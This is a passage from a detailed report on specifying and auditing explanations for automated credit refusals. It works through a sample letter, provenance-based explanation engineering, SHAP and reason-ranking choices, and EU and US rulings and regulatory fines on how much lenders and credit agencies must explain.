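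**How to exercise rights.** The finished letter gives Alex an email address and a reference number, and invites Alex to express a point of view. It offers a review by an officer if Alex thinks some of the data are incorrect, but the right to contest a decision under Article 22(3) has no such condition. Alex might accept that the payments were late but argue that the bank gave them too much weight, or that an illness explains them. A hurried reader could conclude that only a factual error justifies a review.

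**Alternatives.** In the finished text, staff read that Alex's score could have justified a loan of up to £10,000, but that the bank rejected this option because the amount was outside the 20% difference it accepts. One goal on the form is "modifying a behaviour", which the taxonomy defines as teaching recipients how different behaviour could lead to another outcome. But the form lists administrators and business analysts as the recipients, although Alex is the one who could ask for a smaller loan.

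### What Alex learns and what the staff know

The table sets the two texts about Alex's refusal side by side.

| Subject | Letter to Alex | Note for bank staff |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Mentioned without a figure | 715 |
| Threshold | Not mentioned | 750 |
| Payment records | Three late payments, identified by number | Two late payments and one missed payment, identified by number |
| Source of the records | A credit reference agency | A numbered credit report; the agency calculated the score on 3 October 2020 |
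| Rules applied | The loan would harm Alex's finances | The threshold, a responsible lending rule and the Equality Act 2010 |
| Alternative | None | Up to £10,000, with an initial annual rate of 3.7% |
| Review | How to ask for one | When it took place and which officer carried it out |

Some of these differences make sense. Staff who check whether the agency mixed up two people need to know that the bank matched Alex's identity against the electoral register, but most applicants do not. Other differences are harder to justify. The taxonomy's example of confidential content is the weights in the scoring model, so the bank would need a separate reason to withhold the threshold. Knowing that the score was 35 points short would help Alex decide whether to dispute a payment or wait a few months.

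The smaller loan is the most valuable fact that the letter omits. Before the decision, the bank notified Alex that it might find a different amount viable, and that Alex could accept or decline its offer. The bank did find such an amount, but an internal limit stopped it from making the offer. Because the bank had found that the score could support the smaller loan, a cautious lender would have only a weak argument here that someone who has fallen behind on payments should not receive a suggestion to borrow.

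One difference looks like a mistake. Record 70553 is a late payment in Alex's letter but a missed payment in the staff note. A missed payment is usually more serious, and Alex's new evidence addresses every record except this one. If the staff note is correct, the letter gave Alex no reason to treat this record differently from the others.

The staff note also lists 750 as the acceptance threshold but omits the lower threshold for automatic refusal. A score of 715 could therefore fall in the range that an officer should have assessed, and a reviewer could not tell from the note whether the automatic refusal followed the bank's rules.

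Two of the staff explanations do not meet their own specifications. The form for key decision points requires the weights attached to the data, but the finished text omits them because the method does not use the model's internals. The form on the reviewer requires contact details, qualifications and track record. The text gives only a staff number, a job title and a time, so it shows that a review took place but not that the reviewer was qualified.

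### Is "negative credit history" a reason?

The letter states the refusal and then adds, "This is because of negative credit history." That sentence is more like a label for a group of reasons than a specific reason. It could refer to a bankruptcy, an unpaid phone contract or three late payments, and Alex would need to respond differently to each.

The ICO draft's four details for a loan give a more precise test. On its own, the sentence contains a vague risk factor and nothing about the data or the period they cover. The text on the three payments adds specific risk factors, so the whole letter does much better, but it still gives no dates. The staff note dates one late payment to 1 October 2020, two days before the agency calculated the score. Alex would need that date to find the right bank statement. The letter links to the personal data that the bank used, but Alex should not have to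 search a file to find out which payment the bank means.

The letter also combines two separate reasons. Late payments concern Alex's record as a borrower, while an adverse impact on Alex's finances concerns whether Alex can afford this loan. The key decision points in the staff note include the score but not affordability. Alex should check the payment records if the score decided the case, but ask for a smaller amount if affordability did, since correcting the records might then change nothing.

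No real applicant had to act on this letter, but a real bank could easily send one with the same problems, because someone who checked only that every form had a matching sentence would find nothing wrong.

### Where a second expert might differ

Several entries on the forms rest on judgement. The 2022 taxonomy labels the duty to tell people that automated decision-making exists as implicit, although Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR explicitly require it. That label makes sense only if the expert reads Article 22 alone. The taxonomy also labels the duty to explain the decision reached as implicit, which has been out of date in the EU since *Dun & Bradstreet*.

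The goals are just as open to argument. The forms for "why" and "the rationale" list information, accuracy, transparency and trust, but not contesting a decision. A letter that Alex understood and believed could meet all four goals without giving Alex anything to challenge. A second expert would have good reason to add contesting the decision as a goal, because people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it.

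Tsakalakis and colleagues come closer to this in the 2024 version, where they apply the form to the EU's AI Act. They derive eight example requirements. Six are for staff and auditors and cover matters such as where data came from and what the organisation did to reduce bias. The other two are for the person affected and cover the AI system's role and the elements of the decision. For the elements of the decision, the goals include contestability and human intervention, and the suggested content includes the input data, their source and the consequence of the decision.

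Another expert might still reject one choice of wording in this form. Article 86 of the act refers to the "main elements" of a decision, but the form uses "meaningful elements". The bank's internal lending limit could be a main element and still not help Alex to contest the decision, while the date of a late payment could help a great deal despite being minor. The team's wording favours the applicant, and an expert who adopts it should record that it departs from the act. The team also accepts that this requirement needs breaking down further.

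A second expert working on Alex's refusal might merge "why" and "the rationale" into a single form. Its minimum content could be the test that decided the case, the records that affected the result, the date and source of each record, and any smaller loan available. The exemplar narrative might then read:

> We refused your application because your credit score was 715 and this loan requires 750. [Agency] calculated the score on 3 October 2020. Two late payments and one missed payment lowered it: [lender and date of each]. If you think a record is wrong, or that we should have weighed it differently, you can ask a credit officer to review our decision. You may also qualify for a loan of up to £10,000.

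This version is shorter than the original and gives Alex more to act on, but it also commits the bank to more. The word "lowered" is a claim about how the agency's model works. The staff note also includes the claim that the payments affected the score, but the check recorded there shows only that one late payment matched an entry in the credit report. If the agency supplies a score without reasons, the bank would have to make the weaker statement that the payments were on Alex's file. A lawyer might also remove the threshold to protect the bank's lending policy, or reword the last sentence so that nobody mistakes it for an offer. These experts can record their decisions on the form, but it doesn't determine which version is sufficient.

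### A scheme with three questions

Nine fields for each of 19 requirements make 171 entries for a single article of the GDPR, and some organisations will want something lighter. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for explainable AI (XAI) with only three questions: who needs the explanation, what they need explained, and how the organisation should deliver it. The framework draws on earlier research and on design thinking, which starts from the needs of the people who will use a product.

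"Who" corresponds to the intended recipient in the PLEAD form, and "what" to minimum content. The form is weaker on "how". It records when an explanation goes out and to whom, but has no field for its language, length or channel. An applicant who reads little English could receive a letter that satisfies all nine entries and still not understand the refusal. Dhar and colleagues also ask designers to consider whether an explanation could deepen existing inequalities or obscure who is accountable, but an expert could complete every PLEAD form without considering either risk.

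The three questions are less useful for compliance because they leave out which law requires the explanation, whether it is mandatory and what triggers it. Without a record of these, a bank could not tell which letters to revise when Parliament replaced Article 22. "What they need explained" is also as open-ended as the empty box for minimum content, so two experts could still disagree about Alex's letter in the same way.

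An expert could ask the three questions first, in a meeting with call handlers and a few applicants, and then copy the answers into the longer form. The bank would need to add a field to the form for how the explanation is delivered. For Alex, that field might specify a one-page letter in plain English, with the payment records in a table and a telephone number for anyone who would rather hear the reasons from a person.

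## Checking that the system can supply the required content

The bank can list Alex's late payments with their dates and lenders only if its systems hold those details. After the domain expert specifies what an explanation must contain, an engineer has to check that the system can supply it. A requirement can fail this check because nobody recorded the fact, or because the model does not yield a single true reason.

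Missing facts are the simpler problem. A bank may have stored Alex's score without the payment records behind it, or overwritten the old threshold when it set a new one. A school authority may know how far from the school the last child admitted so far lives, but not how far away the last child admitted on offer day lived, before families on the waiting list took up declined places. An engineer can add the missing field for future decisions, but past decisions may stay unexplained.

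The records that the law requires a lender to keep may not be enough to support an explanation. Under the Federal Reserve's text of the official commentary on Regulation B, US lenders must in most cases keep an application for 25 months after notifying the applicant. A lender whose computer decides only from the items entered into it need keep only those items. This preserves the applicant's data, but not necessarily the averages the lender compared them with. Without those averages, the lender cannot show how it chose its reasons.

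### From requirement cs-1b to a sentence

PLEAD's published example of this stage is cs-1b, one of seven requirements for a simulated credit card application. The requirement comes from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The explanation must cover at least the automated decision and the main data points used to make it. In the example narrative, the bank tells the applicant that it used an automated scoring system, which took into account the information in the application and "a credit score produced by a credit referencing agency".

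Huynh and colleagues start from the exemplar narrative and work back to the data. They illustrate some of the steps with related sentences, but cs-1b would go through the same ones:

| Step | Question for the engineer | Answer for cs-1b |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content | What must the applicant learn? | That software made the decision, and the main data it used |
| Exemplar narrative | Which words refer to data about this decision? | "Credit score" and "credit referencing agency" |
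| Provenance pattern | What must the system record? | The decision, the application, the score, the agency and the links between them |
| Query | How will the software find those records? | Start at the decision and follow the links back |
| Sentence template | How do the records become text? | Fixed wording with gaps for the data |

The team records provenance in PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. PROV has three basic types: entities, such as a credit score; activities, such as assessing an application; and agents, such as a bank or its software. A provenance pattern is a small diagram of these with blanks. One published pattern links an electoral record to the organisation that provided it. The bank's system logs the names and values for each decision, and the explanation software uses them to fill in the blanks when someone needs an explanation.

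*Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions*, a set of slides by Moreau, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, includes a completed record for a fictional applicant, Joyce Patel. The bank's software took 19 seconds to refuse her a credit card on 21 June 2021. The record includes her application, her score of 657 and the threshold of 739. It also shows that she missed payments in November 2020 and January 2021 and paid late in March 2021, all on the same card account. An engineer could use this record to supply everything in cs-1b, and also to produce a much more useful letter.

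The record also lists an address as first confirmed in June 2021 and last confirmed in January 2021, which is impossible. This is harmless in invented data, but a real system could copy such an error into a letter. The engineer should therefore test whether the values make sense as well as whether they exist.

The query for cs-1b would start at the decision, follow the links back to the application and the credit score, and find the agency that produced the score. The published query, which is for another sentence, similarly collects every credit record from which the decision derives, directly or through intermediate steps.

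The sentence template, which the team calls an explanation plan, sets out a sentence's grammar and marks where data will go. SimpleNLG, an open-source program, then produces the text. The published template generates sentences stating that the applicant's credit score "was impacted by" the records the query found.

That wording implies more than the query can establish. The query shows that the decision derives from a record, but not whether the record changed the score or in which direction, so the software might list a record that made no difference. The exemplar narrative for cs-1b avoids this problem because it states only that the system "takes into account" the data. An engineer therefore has to check the verbs in a template as carefully as the gaps.

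cs-1b is easy to supply partly because its narrative gives so little detail. The minimum content calls for the main data points, but the narrative refers to "the information provided in your application". Joyce's application includes her income, job title, length of employment and home ownership, and the sentence does not identify which of these mattered. An engineer who notices this should return the requirement to the domain expert before building anything.

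### What the explanations cost to build

Huynh and colleagues measured the engineering work in both of their test scenarios:

| | Credit card | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation requirements | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance patterns | 11 | 7 |
| Queries | 11 | 4 |
| Sentence templates | 22 | 11 |
| Person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | About 6.5 | About 2 |

The team built the credit card explanations first, while parts of the explanation software were unfinished, so the 29.6 days include some of the work on that software. The team therefore considers the school figure more representative. The school work also benefited from reusing the finished software, which needed no further development. Within each scenario, several sentences could share one query.

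The engineers revised earlier work 13 times, and seven of those revisions involved two engineers. Sometimes a sentence needed a fact that its query did not retrieve, so they changed the query. In other cases the system had never recorded the fact, so they had to change the provenance pattern too. A legal expert had already finished the requirements before these revisions, so a complete specification does not guarantee that the data will be available.

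Adding a missing fact was relatively easy because the team simulated the decisions and could change what the simulation recorded. A bank might have to alter a live lending system or negotiate with the supplier of its scores. The figures also exclude the legal analysis and the work of connecting the explanation software to a real decision system. For a bank that starts from the statutes, the legal analysis could easily take more work than the engineering.

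The times are also rough estimates. Huynh and colleagues multiplied the time between the first and last changes saved in their version-control system by the share of each engineer's time spent on the project. The three engineers' shares were 50%, 25% and 5%, which add up to 0.8 of a full-time person. The 3.2 person-days for schools therefore correspond to four working days, and one more day of work before the first saved change would have raised the total by a quarter.

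All three engineers belonged to the research team and knew the method well. The team calls two hours per sentence an upper bound because it had no graphical tools to speed up the work. That may be true for the team, but another organisation's first attempt would probably take longer.

### Principal reasons depend on the comparison

PLEAD's method covers the records around a model. US lenders also have to calculate which scored factors were the principal reasons for a refusal. Under the CFPB commentary, they can measure the applicant's shortfalls against all applicants or against those at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is also allowed if it gives substantially similar results to either of these.

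Consider an invented scorecard with three factors, where a higher score is better:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 40 | 60 | 20 | 65 | **25** |
| Income | 55 | 70 | 15 | 60 | 5 |
| Time at address | 20 | 45 | **25** | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 115 | 175 | 60 | 155 | 40 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in time at address when compared with all applicants, but in credit history when compared with those who just passed, even though the applicant, the scorecard and the decision are the same.

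The choice matters to the applicant because someone told that the main reason was time at address can do little except wait, while someone told that it was credit history has a reason to check their credit report for errors. If the lender gives two reasons, the problem mostly disappears here, because both methods select credit history and time at address, though in a different order. On a real scorecard with a dozen factors and room for four reasons, the two methods could still produce different lists.

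Neither calculation shows the applicant how to get approved. Suppose the pass mark is 150. If the applicant's credit history score rose to 65 points, the average among applicants who just passed, the total would rise to 140 and the lender would still refuse. An organisation that wants to explain what would have changed the decision needs a separate requirement and a separate calculation.

The specification should therefore name the comparison group, the number of reasons and the date of the averages. The commentary allows a lender to calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it, so they could be several years old.

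The Fair Credit Reporting Act may also require a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. According to the CFPB commentary, these factors do not replace the lender's reasons for refusing credit. If an agency calculated the score, the engineer has to obtain the key factors from the agency and keep them separate from the lender's own reasons.

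### The same problem in feature attribution

For a scorecard that only adds up points, SHAP gives the same results as the table. Each factor's SHAP value is the applicant's points minus the average points in the comparison group. The values are −20, −15 and −25 when the comparison group is all applicants, and −25, −5 and −10 when it is those who just passed. An engineer who runs SHAP has to supply comparison data, and the choice of data can decide which reason comes first.

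*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that a refusal notice should use a comparison close to the pass mark. The notice has to explain why the lender refused applicants instead of approving them, and is partly meant to show them where they fell short. This is a good reason to compare the applicant above with those who just passed.

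The choice of comparison group can still change which factor ranks first. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the worse score. They then compared the applicant with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar. This group used 27% of their available credit on average, and revolving credit use became the leading factor.

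How a lender groups its data also affects which reasons it gives. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a person's credit limit, balance and percentage of credit used as one factor, because the percentage is the balance divided by the limit. If a lender treated them as three factors, it could split one large problem into three that are each too small to make the list of reasons.

#### When factors interact

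In many models, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so the lender has to decide how to divide their joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal notices. It groups related inputs into factors that a lender can describe to an applicant. Like SHAP, it calculates each factor's contribution by averaging its effect over every possible order of the factors, but it compares the applicant with a single approved profile. The factors with the largest contributions become the reasons given in the notice.

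In their example, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 points to an applicant's risk only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 points by itself and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The points are on a logarithmic scale, and a higher total means a greater risk of default.

| Factor | Contribution under the method | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
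| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. If the figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than correcting either of those, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of improving each one alone does not always work either. Suppose a model applies a single penalty if an applicant has a short credit history, high credit use, or both. If an applicant has both, improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender has to justify its method by the purpose of the notice, since there is no single mathematically correct method.

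#### Who chooses the method

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) raised an earlier and broader objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They considered explanations that software generates after a complex model has made its decision, and argued that such a model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for its output. Each explanation method summarises the model differently, and all the summaries can be plausible.

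When four methods, including LIME and two versions of SHAP, were applied to the same prediction about the same person, one version of SHAP gave a high score to the first of the 12 inputs, while another method ranked the ninth highest. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 different contrastive explanations. In a constructed example, changing the comparison data moved almost all of the SHAP score from one input to another.

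Choosing a different model can also change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. In the credit data, when two models reached the same decision about a typical person, fewer than half of the contrastive explanations that worked for one model also worked for the other.

Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods were bound to disagree because they measure different things. That does not help a refused applicant, whose interests are opposed to the bank's. The bank chooses the method, its settings and the comparison data, so without stating anything false, it could pick the combination that makes its decisions hardest to challenge.

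They conclude that these methods are unsuitable for meeting legal transparency duties in such disputes. An outside examiner with access to the model would do better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. This argument is persuasive for discrimination, which an examiner can look for by comparing the model's results across groups. It is less persuasive for a letter about Alex's late payments, because Alex can check those records whichever method selected them. A bank can also limit its discretion by fixing the method in advance, applying it to every applicant and recording any change.

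Later research has not found a neutral way to pick the best explanation. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour:

- **Infidelity:** how badly the attribution scores predict changes in the model's output when the inputs change.
- **Sufficiency:** whether the selected inputs alone are enough to keep the output about the same.
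- **Comprehensiveness:** whether removing the selected inputs changes the output.

They prove that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose two fields record the same late payment and the model needs only one of them. An explanation that selects one field does well on sufficiency, because that field alone keeps the output the same, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the model can still use the other field when the first is removed. A bank that reports a high faithfulness score should therefore state which measure it used and why that measure suits a refusal letter.

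Günther and colleagues describe two results from 2025 that add to these doubts. They showed that explanations of a single decision, such as SHAP values, are informative about a model only if it is simple enough. Hwang and others found that SHAP explanations are sensitive to how the data are represented, so the bank's choice of representation can also affect the reasons.

### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues' Explanation Cards are a practical reply to this criticism. They state the limits within which an explanation holds. The organisation providing the explanation has to work out those limits, so applicants do not need to know how the algorithm behaves. Two of the 2022 critics, Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, co-wrote the proposal.

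One sample card uses a model trained on German credit data. The bank has refused a loan because the applicant has no savings, and suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds for any amount above 100 Deutschmarks, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. Similar applicants under 26.5 years old would get the same advice.

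To write such a card, the bank has to examine how the model treats cases close to the suggested one. Günther and colleagues identify three assumptions that a reader is likely to make:

| Assumption | What the applicant would infer | What the bank has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Saving more than the suggested amount is fine | The model still approves the loan as savings rise |
| Stability of the suggestion | The advice survives small changes in circumstances | The model approves every case within a stated range of the suggested one |
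| Stability around the applicant | Similar people would get the same advice | The same change works for people within a stated range of the applicant |

A contrastive explanation is provably informative, in a technical sense, if either kind of stability holds. If neither does, it gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. The range may still be too narrow to be useful, but the card shows this.

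Their second card is for a doctor who wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. It shows the SHAP values for age among the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, and how much that patient's predicted risk changes when only age varies. In one example, the SHAP values rose with age although the patient's predicted risk would have fallen. A bank's model validators could use the same check before approving SHAP values as reasons for refusal.

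Cards can help domain experts as well as applicants. A lending manager might read on a card that opening a checking account could undo the effect of saving. The manager would probably want to know why, and might find a fault in the model.

But a card does not settle which explanation the bank should give. The bank could attach an accurate card to advice about savings without mentioning that it would have approved a smaller loan. The sample loan card comes from a decision tree, a model whose rules are fairly easy to read, and reliable ranges may be harder to find for a more complex model. The ranges apply only to the current model, so a bank that expects to replace it should put an expiry date on the card. Günther and colleagues have left it to future studies to test whether cards reduce misunderstandings.

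### Templates and language models

Both PLEAD and Explanation Cards can produce their text from templates. A language model could write more varied letters with less preparation, but Huynh and colleagues decided against using one. They argue that explanations required by law must be precise, serve a specific purpose and not mislead, whereas language models can produce false or biased statements. Templates also let them reuse the same software components in different applications.

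With a template, a lawyer can approve a sentence before the bank sends it to thousands of people, and an engineer can trace each value in it to a record. Applicants with the same facts get the same words. But a mistake in the template affects everyone. The phrase "was impacted by" would be just as misleading in a template as in generated text, although the bank would only have to correct it once.

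Huynh and colleagues did not compare their templates with generated text, and the survey they cite on false statements dates from 2023. Language models have improved greatly since then, so Huynh and colleagues' argument is weaker as a general claim about accuracy. It still holds for traceability, because a reader cannot tell from a fluent sentence which record it came from.

In the 2025 and 2026 tests on legal texts, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both had particular trouble with exceptions and with links between rules, which suggests where the remaining risk lies. Neither test involved refusal letters, but a letter to Alex could fail in a similar way by misstating how his payments led to the refusal, even if it was easy to read and listed the right payments.

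A bank can use a language model without letting it choose the reasons. The model could draft the templates for a lawyer to approve, or reword a finished letter for an applicant who reads little English. In the second case, a program should compare every figure, date, lender and reason in the new version with the original data, and send the standard letter if anything differs. Words such as "because" and "mainly" are harder to check automatically, so the bank could require the model to copy the sentence that gives the reason word for word, or have an employee check the new version.

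## What courts and regulators accept as a sufficient explanation

A court or regulator may find that a refusal letter explains too little, even if the bank can check every figure in it against its own records. Most European rulings on whether an explanation is sufficient concern credit scores. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month.

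### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated the customer, CK, as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

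According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) later gave in the case, the agency sent CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court held that CK could not understand from this how the agency had reached its prediction about her, and that the agency should at least have given proper reasons for being unable to say more.

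CK had won, but she received nothing new. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied, although it had disclosed nothing since. CK challenged this in the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency had to provide. The expert listed four items:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
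- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify the other items. She had good reason to check, because the score the agency sent her indicated very good credit, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she was not creditworthy enough for a commitment of €10 a month. An explanation of the score would not have helped her challenge that assessment.

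The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires. The CJEU reasoned that the right to an explanation of an automated decision exists mainly so that people can express a view on the decision and contest it. They cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons, so the right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned. However complex the processing is, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form.

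Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. A mathematician could have used the formula and CK's data to recalculate her score, but CK would not have learned which details had counted against her. The CJEU did not forbid companies from attaching a formula to a readable explanation.

The CJEU also suggested a simpler explanation, saying the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This permits a contrastive explanation without requiring one. A company that gave only a contrastive explanation would be taking a risk, because the person must also be able to understand which of their data the system used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an unofficial press release, adds that the person should understand how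 the system used that data. The expert's ranges would help in writing a contrastive explanation, since they show where a change in someone's data starts to affect the score.

The CJEU dealt separately with the two things CK wanted to verify. She could use her right to a copy of her personal data to check whether the agency had her correct address. But if equal weighting produced a good score and the actual profiling produced a bad one, the agency had to explain the difference and how it reached the result on which the phone operator acted.

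The CJEU set the standard and left the Vienna court to decide what the agency had to hand over. It did not adopt the expert's list or write its own.

### Trade secrets

Before the judgment, credit agencies in Germany and Austria could rely on secrecy with some confidence. Blasek (2025) summarises a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under the data protection law of the time, that let agencies keep secret the score formula, the weight of each element and the way they form comparison groups. An Austrian statute generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret.

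The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion of that kind. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. A judge could, for example, compare CK's score with other customers' scores without showing her theirs.

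Taken literally, this requires a company to send in its material whenever it withholds something as secret, which could overwhelm a small authority. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), seems to expect less. In a letter to the credit industry 12 days after the judgment, it asked companies that invoke secrecy to make the information available where necessary, so that it can weigh the interests. A bank should therefore be ready to produce the information. For each item it withholds, its specification should record what the bank's letter tells the applicant instead and why the item is secret, because an authority could do little with the word "confidential" alone.

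EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a bank's scoring model could easily qualify. Alex's late payments could not plausibly qualify, since they are facts about Alex's own account. The score threshold is less clear. A competitor might learn from it how much risk the bank accepts, but the bank would struggle to call the threshold secret if it already prints it in some letters.

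### What national courts have required

In the same letter, the Datenschutzbehörde told the industry to expect a high standard. It said that a blanket description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that the answer had to concern the person's own case. It also warned that it could fine companies whose answers were inadequate.

The administrative court in Wiesbaden, Germany, went into more detail in its ruling of 19 November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the case, which concerned a €5,000 loan that TeamBank had refused in 2018. The credit agency SCHUFA had given the applicant a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although the applicant had no negative payment records and had kept up with a mortgage. SCHUFA supplied a general list of the types of data it uses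 and explained that borrowers of this loan product tend to default more often, but it did not explain why this applicant had scored badly.

The court held that SCHUFA must:

- identify the categories of data it used, and state whether they included data about the neighbourhood
- explain why those categories help to predict repayment
- rank the factors by their influence on this score, starting with the strongest
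- explain how changes to individual data would alter the score
- explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk

SCHUFA may keep its formulas, coefficients and comparison groups secret. Its case for withholding everything else was weak because it had announced in April 2025 that consumers would be able to calculate a new version of the score themselves from 12 published criteria.

This list is the closest thing to a specification that any of these courts has produced, and it is stricter than the CJEU's judgment. The CJEU allowed a court to accept information about how different data would change the result, whereas the Wiesbaden court required both that information and a ranking of the factors. Applicants will find the ranking hard to check because it can depend on the comparison group, which SCHUFA need not reveal. A higher court could still shorten the list, because the Wiesbaden court allowed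 appeals. The court also left enforcement to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who must make SCHUFA comply but can choose how.

#### Whether there is a decision to explain

Other disputes were about whether a decision was automated at all. In one Austrian case, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the supplier had used a score from the agency KSV1870, and that the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) found no human involvement in the rejection.

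In a decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025), the authority held that KSV1870 had made an unlawful automated decision about the customer and had not provided the information that Article 14(2)(g) of the GDPR requires. According to datenschutz notizen, the authority accepted that the supplier's own automated check was necessary for the contract, but reprimanded the supplier for giving too little information about it. Both companies therefore owed the customer information after a single refusal.

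A credit agency may not have to explain a score unless someone has made an actual decision about the applicant. In 2019, a mail-order company looked up a man's score. The company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by instalments if their scores were too low. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and a lower court dismissed the credit agency's appeal because clients generally relied on such scores. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned that ruling in June 2026 because the possibility of a decision was not enough, and the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made one about the man.

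German courts have differed in how much they help applicants. In April 2025, a regional court in Munich (LG München II, 2025) dismissed a claim, holding that an agency need not explain its scoring logic if there is no automated decision under Article 22. It also allowed the agency to treat its algorithm as a trade secret. Later that month, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) made it easier for applicants to prove that there was an automated decision. If a company pays for an agency's scores, the court presumes that the score strongly influenced the company's decision, unless someone shows otherwise.

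The difference matters because a refused applicant usually cannot see how the lender used the score. A bank can spare applicants a dispute over this by naming the agency in the refusal letter and stating whether the agency's score decided the outcome. The new credit directive should make the question less important for ordinary consumer loans, because its right to an explanation does not require the decision to be solely automated.

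### Two German fines

Data protection authorities in Berlin and Hamburg have each fined a financial company that refused credit card applications automatically and then failed to explain the refusals to customers who asked.

The Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023. MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine due to GDPR violation* explains that the bank had asked the applicant for details such as occupation and income, and that its software rejected the application based on these and other data. When the customer asked why, the bank gave only general information about scoring.

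In its reply, the bank did not tell this customer why it had refused them. The customer could not tell whether the problem was income, occupation or information the bank had obtained elsewhere, so could not know whether the bank had made a mistake. The Berlin authority imposed the fine almost two years before the CJEU's judgment, when many lawyers still thought general information was enough.

Hamburg's fine of €492,000 followed in September 2025. *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), from the city's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), reports that the company rejected several customers with good credit standing and did not adequately meet its duties to inform them when they asked for reasons. The announcement does not specify what the replies left out, but datenschutz notizen describes them as boilerplate with no intelligible information about the logic.

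Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, came closer to stating a standard by saying that when software makes a decision about people, the organisation must be able to explain the main reasons in a way those people can understand. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process.

Both fines show that a bank can't answer a request for reasons by repeating the general description in its privacy notice, but neither establishes how much detail would have been enough.

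### The American circulars

US regulators have faced a similar problem with lenders who give vague reasons. In May 2022 the CFPB issued Circular 2022-03, which confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use algorithms too complex for them to understand. The CFPB withdrew this guidance in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

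Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender using the checklist of reasons on the official sample forms may not tick the closest reason if it is not the true one. The lender has to change the form, or tick "other" and write in the actual reason. A lender should confirm that the circular still stands before citing it. Even when current, such circulars are only statements of policy and create no duties, but this one gives useful examples of how the CFPB has read the rules.

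| What the lender acted on | Reason that is probably inadequate | What the lender should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's occupation | "Insufficient projected income" | The occupation |
| Where a cardholder shops or what they buy | "Purchasing history" | Details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods |
| References from banks only | "Insufficient credit references" | "Insufficient bank references" |

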